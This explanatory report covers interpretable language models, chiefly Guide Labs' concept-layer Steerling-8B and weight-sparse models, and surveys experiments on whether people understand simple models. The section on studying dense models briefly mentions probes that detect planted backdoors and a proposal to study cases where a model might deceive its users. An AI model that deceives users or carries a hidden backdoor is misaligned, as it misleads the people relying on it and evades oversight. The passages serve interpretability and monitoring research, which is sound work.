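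The company Guide Labs built a large example, Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it gets around an incomplete list. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of about 33,000 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without names. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever both parts miss. The last step is linear, so every word's score is the sum of contributions from these three parts. For example, the score for "verdict" might be 3.8, with 2.7 from a concept for criminal trials, 0.8 from the unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. Removing the trial concept's contribution would lower the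 score to 1.1.

The three parts add up exactly even when the concepts are poor, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two leave out. A split of this kind is informative only if the concepts account for most of the total and their names describe them accurately.

Guide Labs therefore trained the model to use them. Software labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts, and training penalized the model for predicting the wrong ones. Training also penalized overlap between named and unnamed concepts, and sometimes dropped the remainder so the model could not depend on it. For much of training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels to limit leakage. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each prediction.

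The layers that compute the concepts remain opaque, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Steerling's benchmark results

The table compares Steerling's average scores with those of open models of similar size. The first column covers seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The second covers six benchmarks after further training to follow instructions.

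| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Guide Labs describes Steerling's base model as within about 10% of the average of the other models. That average includes two weak models, which Steerling beats. Steerling trails the other four by 8 to 16 points, and after instruction training it trails the best three by 18 to 22 points.

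The concept layer is probably not the main reason. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling also saw little mathematics and code in its main training run, and a badly chosen training schedule made it lose some of what it had learned. Later training repaired only part of this.

A fairer test compares models that differ only in the concept layer. Guide Labs trained such pairs with amounts of computing that varied by a factor of about 1,000, and found that the models with concepts did not fall further behind as computing increased. For ordinary left-to-right models, ten times more computing reduced the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. This faster improvement is partly an artefact, because the concept layer took up 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling, which put the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrank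 as model size increased. The experiment is good evidence that the performance gap does not widen with more computing, but all of its models were much smaller than Steerling, so the gap at eight billion parameters remains an extrapolation.

### What passes outside the named concepts

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction goes through concepts with

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

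where each term is a part of the chosen word's score. The average was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction training. At least a tenth of each prediction, on average, therefore passes outside all concepts. The share outside the *named* concepts is larger, because these percentages also count the 100,000 unnamed ones.

Ignoring the signs can also make the remainder look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4.5 and the remainder adds 0.5. The formula gives 95%, but the remainder contributes half of the final score of 1.

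Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026), its announcement of the model, that deleting the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained a smaller model without a remainder, that model was so much less capable that the company kept the remainder in Steerling.

People can name some of the unnamed concepts after training. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs identified one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. Like the rules for XNNTab's features, these names are interpretations and need the same checks. The names given in advance fit fairly well, averaging 3.8 out of 5 when a language model judged whether each named concept favoured suitable words.

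Users can also steer the model by strengthening a concept directly. Before Guide Labs trained Steerling to respond to steering, this produced more of the desired concept than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was much worse. On a combined score out of 2, steering got 1.02 and prompting got 1.16. Extra training raised steering's score to 1.15, about the same as prompting had scored before that training.

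### Paying for interpretability or studying dense models

Neither approach has produced a model close to the frontier systems of late 2026. The sparse models complete short pieces of Python, and Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Steerling solves 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a basic programming test, and trails LLaMA3 8B, a small model from 2024.

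A concept layer adds little computation to a large model, so a company could plausibly include one in a frontier system, but it would make only the last step interpretable. Weight sparsity applies to every layer but requires a prohibitive amount of compute. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. If Gao and colleagues' estimate held at that scale, an equally capable sparse model would need between 16 million and 161 million GPU-hours.

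One argument for accepting lower performance in exchange for built-in interpretability is that explanations added after training are weak. Guide Labs points out that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. Fixing a list of concepts before training gives every version of a model the same concepts, although it doesn't guarantee that each version uses them in the same way. Gao and colleagues instead think that studying simple, sparse models could teach researchers which mechanisms to look for in dense ones, though they don't expect anyone to deploy sparse models at the frontier.

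That depends on whether sparse and dense models work alike. The bracket mistake that both kinds made suggests that they sometimes do. Gao and colleagues also found that the same tokens tend to be hard for both kinds, and that the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different starting points. However, the same tokens can be hard for two models for different reasons, and all this evidence comes from small models trained on code.

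The case for studying dense models directly is that they are the ones people use, and partial understanding is already useful. Barez and colleagues note that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values can identify refusals and deliberately planted backdoors. Other researchers have traced circuits in production models, though they need a separate diagram for each prompt and can't fully explain the attention patterns. For a company that has to monitor a model this year, these tools are more practical than a readable model that can only complete short programs.

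Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of input, such as cases where a dense model might deceive its users. This would need far less computing than explaining the whole model. It might still fail, because capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Gao and colleagues accept.

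## Experiments on whether people understand simple models

A bank that gives up accuracy for a readable model expects its staff to understand that model better. When researchers count a model's rules, terms or connections, they usually assume that having fewer makes it easier to understand. Experiments can test this by giving people models in different forms and measuring what they do with them.

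### Pricing apartments with visible or hidden weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment and the same prediction. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of those features or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The two models were almost equally accurate.

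The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet therefore gets

$$350{,}000 + 540{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 630{,}000$$

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed much better than the others, so the model was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But in an analysis not planned in advance, people who saw the eight-feature model's weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

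Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. People with the visible two-feature model deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature one.

The third experiment confirmed this with another measure. A thousand new participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated what share of the distance to the model's prediction each person moved. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half of the way. This share did not differ significantly between the same two versions, and labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" instead of "Model"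 made no difference.

The model's obvious weakness is that it adds the same amount to the price for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction. This happened again in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to a tenth of the originals. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model estimated the price more accurately than people with it, and seeing the weights made estimates even less accurate.

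Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights distracted people from the odd layout. The guessing step was another possible cause, since people who knew the weights could accurately guess the inflated price, which may have raised their own estimates. In the third experiment, where people began with their own estimates, visible weights did no harm. In the fourth, 800 people skipped the guessing step, and those who saw the weights again corrected the price less. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant. Distraction therefore seems to explain at least part of the problem, and a warning can offset it.

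These results come from tests with a few unusual apartments and one kind of model. A decision tree or rule list might distract people more or less than that model did.

### Students at risk and houses to inspect

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of model on two public-policy problems. One was to predict which students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to send inspectors. The data covered 1,044 Portuguese students and 21,613 houses in King County, Washington.

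For each problem, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education or in real estate. Each participant saw an interpretable model and an opaque one. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The opaque model was a random forest, with or without SHAP values, which give each feature's contribution to a single prediction. Participants had to say what each model would predict for a particular student or house, and which feature mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood each model and how confusing they found it.

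The interpretable models as a group did not differ significantly from the opaque ones on either question for either problem. Participants also found the interpretable models more confusing. Bell and colleagues concluded that opaque models can be as explainable as interpretable ones, and suggested that extra information about a model may overload its users.

However, the averages combine a tree and a regression that had opposite strengths. On the housing problem, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than the regression's or that of the forest without SHAP values. They predicted the forest with SHAP values best, but its lead over the tree was not significant. When people had to name the most important feature, they did worst with the tree. Of the 76 people who saw it, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade, so at least 46 were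 wrong. Many picked the feature at the top of the diagram. With the regression's formula, 71 of 84 people answered correctly. Each display helped with a different question, because a reader can trace one house through a tree diagram, while a formula shows weights that apply to every house.

The forest was also less opaque than usual because everyone saw how important each feature was to the model overall, which answered one of the two questions. Each participant answered each question only once per model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

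Bell and colleagues add that opaque models may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable. On both problems, the best opaque and interpretable models were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. The gap was larger for the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, where XGBoost had a precision of 85%, compared with 78% for the tree. Precision in that quarter is what matters to an office that can inspect only that many houses. But the participants saw the random forest instead of XGBoost, and the forest also had a precision of 78%.

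### Rules, weights and familiar concepts

A study with many more questions per person also found that the best form of explanation varies. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features. They explained each network with a surrogate, either a tree or a set of linear weights, and chose test cases so that both surrogates agreed with the network 90% of the time. The 340 participants predicted the network's answer in 40 cases and then, in another 40, tried to reverse its answer by changing one feature. They saw the explanation in only some of the cases.

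On mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. Accuracy fell to 63.9% when the tree was out of sight, while people who had learned the weights did about as well without them. On wines, with no explanation in view, people were correct 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with a tree. People also reversed the network's answer more often with weights (43.6% of cases) than with a tree (26.8%). The tree may have suited the mushroom data better because they were less linear.

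Model size made no significant difference, but the trees had only two or three levels and the linear models had only three or six weights. Size probably matters over a wider range. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 100 people, in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

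The 340 participants were also a select group, because another 300 people were excluded after failing a simple test of whether they understood the display. A bank that explains its decisions to customers has to explain them to people who would fail such a test, too.

Other studies suggest that an explanation's form can matter as much as its accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people explanations of a simulated classifier that were from 55% to 100% correct. Fewer people could predict the classifier when the explanations were less correct, but even with perfect ones only some participants did much better than chance. A surrogate's fidelity score therefore can't show whether anyone will understand it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two ways of telling people what would change a prediction. A loan applicant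 might learn that a debt ratio of 0.30 would lead to approval, or that any ratio from 0 to 0.33 would. Only explanations with ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation.

People can sometimes predict what a very complicated model will do without being given an explanation. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, but performed close to chance when a simple algorithm ranked them by commas as a share of all punctuation. Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that applied a single familiar concept much as a person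 would, and 54% for the rest.

This shows that a model's size is a poor guide to whether people can predict it. But participants had to work out each rule themselves, which removed the main advantage of a simple algorithm, that it is easy to explain. A platform could explain the comma rule in one sentence, and people who correctly identified their algorithm's rule predicted it 97.5% of the time. Being able to predict a model because it usually agrees with you also does little to help you find its mistakes.

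### Doctors

In medicine, the best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from skin cancer diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The doctors first saw the images with only a model's diagnosis, then with an explanation that named visible signs of melanoma and marked where they were, much as a concept bottleneck does. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles classified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

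The gain is less than half an image per doctor. Because the explanations always came second, some of it may come from the doctors looking at the images again.

The benefit seems to depend on who reads the explanation and what form it takes. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists improved more when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with prototypes.

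Explanations may not protect doctors from a bad model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. The drop combines the effect of the bad advice with any effect of the explanations, so it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without explanations.

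Doctors' opinions are a weak substitute for testing whether they understand a model. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular professionals praised charts of SHAP values, but one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that studies of explained or interpretable models for kidney disease generally did not test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

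### How the measure changes the trade-off

Many researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by using a stand-in for understanding, most commonly the number of terms in a model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim of three ways to evaluate explanations. One uses a stand-in, and the other two rely on human judgement.

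*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how well a program can predict outcomes from a model's explanations alone. An opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model had 0.900. A predictor rebuilt from the opaque model's SHAP values reached 0.895, so the explanations contained nearly as much information about the task as the whole additive model. However, a program can combine far more SHAP values than a person could, so this result doesn't show that people would learn as much from them.

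The apartment experiments show how much the choice of measure matters, because they apply several measures to the same models.

| Measure | Two features with visible weights, compared with eight features and hidden weights |
|---|---|
| Number of features | simpler |
| Accuracy of the model alone | about the same |
| Predicting the model's output | much better |
| Following the model when it is right | no significant difference |
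| Correcting a large mistake | visible weights did harm in three of four experiments |
| Accuracy of people's final estimates in the first experiment | no meaningful difference |

If the eight-feature model had been more accurate, a team that measured only how well people could predict a model's output would have found a trade-off between accuracy and understanding, but a team that measured people's final estimates might have found no reason to use the simpler model. The right measure depends on the job. A field worker who applies a rule from memory needs to be able to work out its output, while a bank whose loan officers can overrule the model needs to know how good the officers' final decisions are.

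### Models for auditors and developers

Advocates of simple models can reply that lay users are not the only people who read them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) distinguishes engineers, who need to find out why a model makes errors, from end users, who need broad reasons for trusting or overriding it. The lay participants in these experiments were like end users, and typically had less than an hour with a model. An auditor can spend days on one, and needs to find a fault like the asthma pattern only once to protect every later patient.

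The apartment experiments support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trick apartments by reading the regression's weights and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model. Yet showing participants the same weights made them less likely to correct for it.

Seeing the exact model also gives an auditor more certainty than seeing an explanation of an opaque one. The regression's formula applies to every house, including those nobody has tested, while a chart of SHAP values describes the prediction for one house. This advantage shrinks as the model gets larger.

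The evidence for this reply is mainly cases such as the asthma pattern and the manhole records. None of the experiments in this section gave auditors simple and opaque models with known faults and counted how many faults they found in each. Such an experiment would test the reply more directly than any study of lay users.

A bank could give its auditors the full model but hide the weights from loan officers until they ask. It could also warn loan officers about unusual applicants and have them record their own judgement before they see the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest all three measures. Their experiments support the warning most directly, but hiding the weights until someone asks remains untested.
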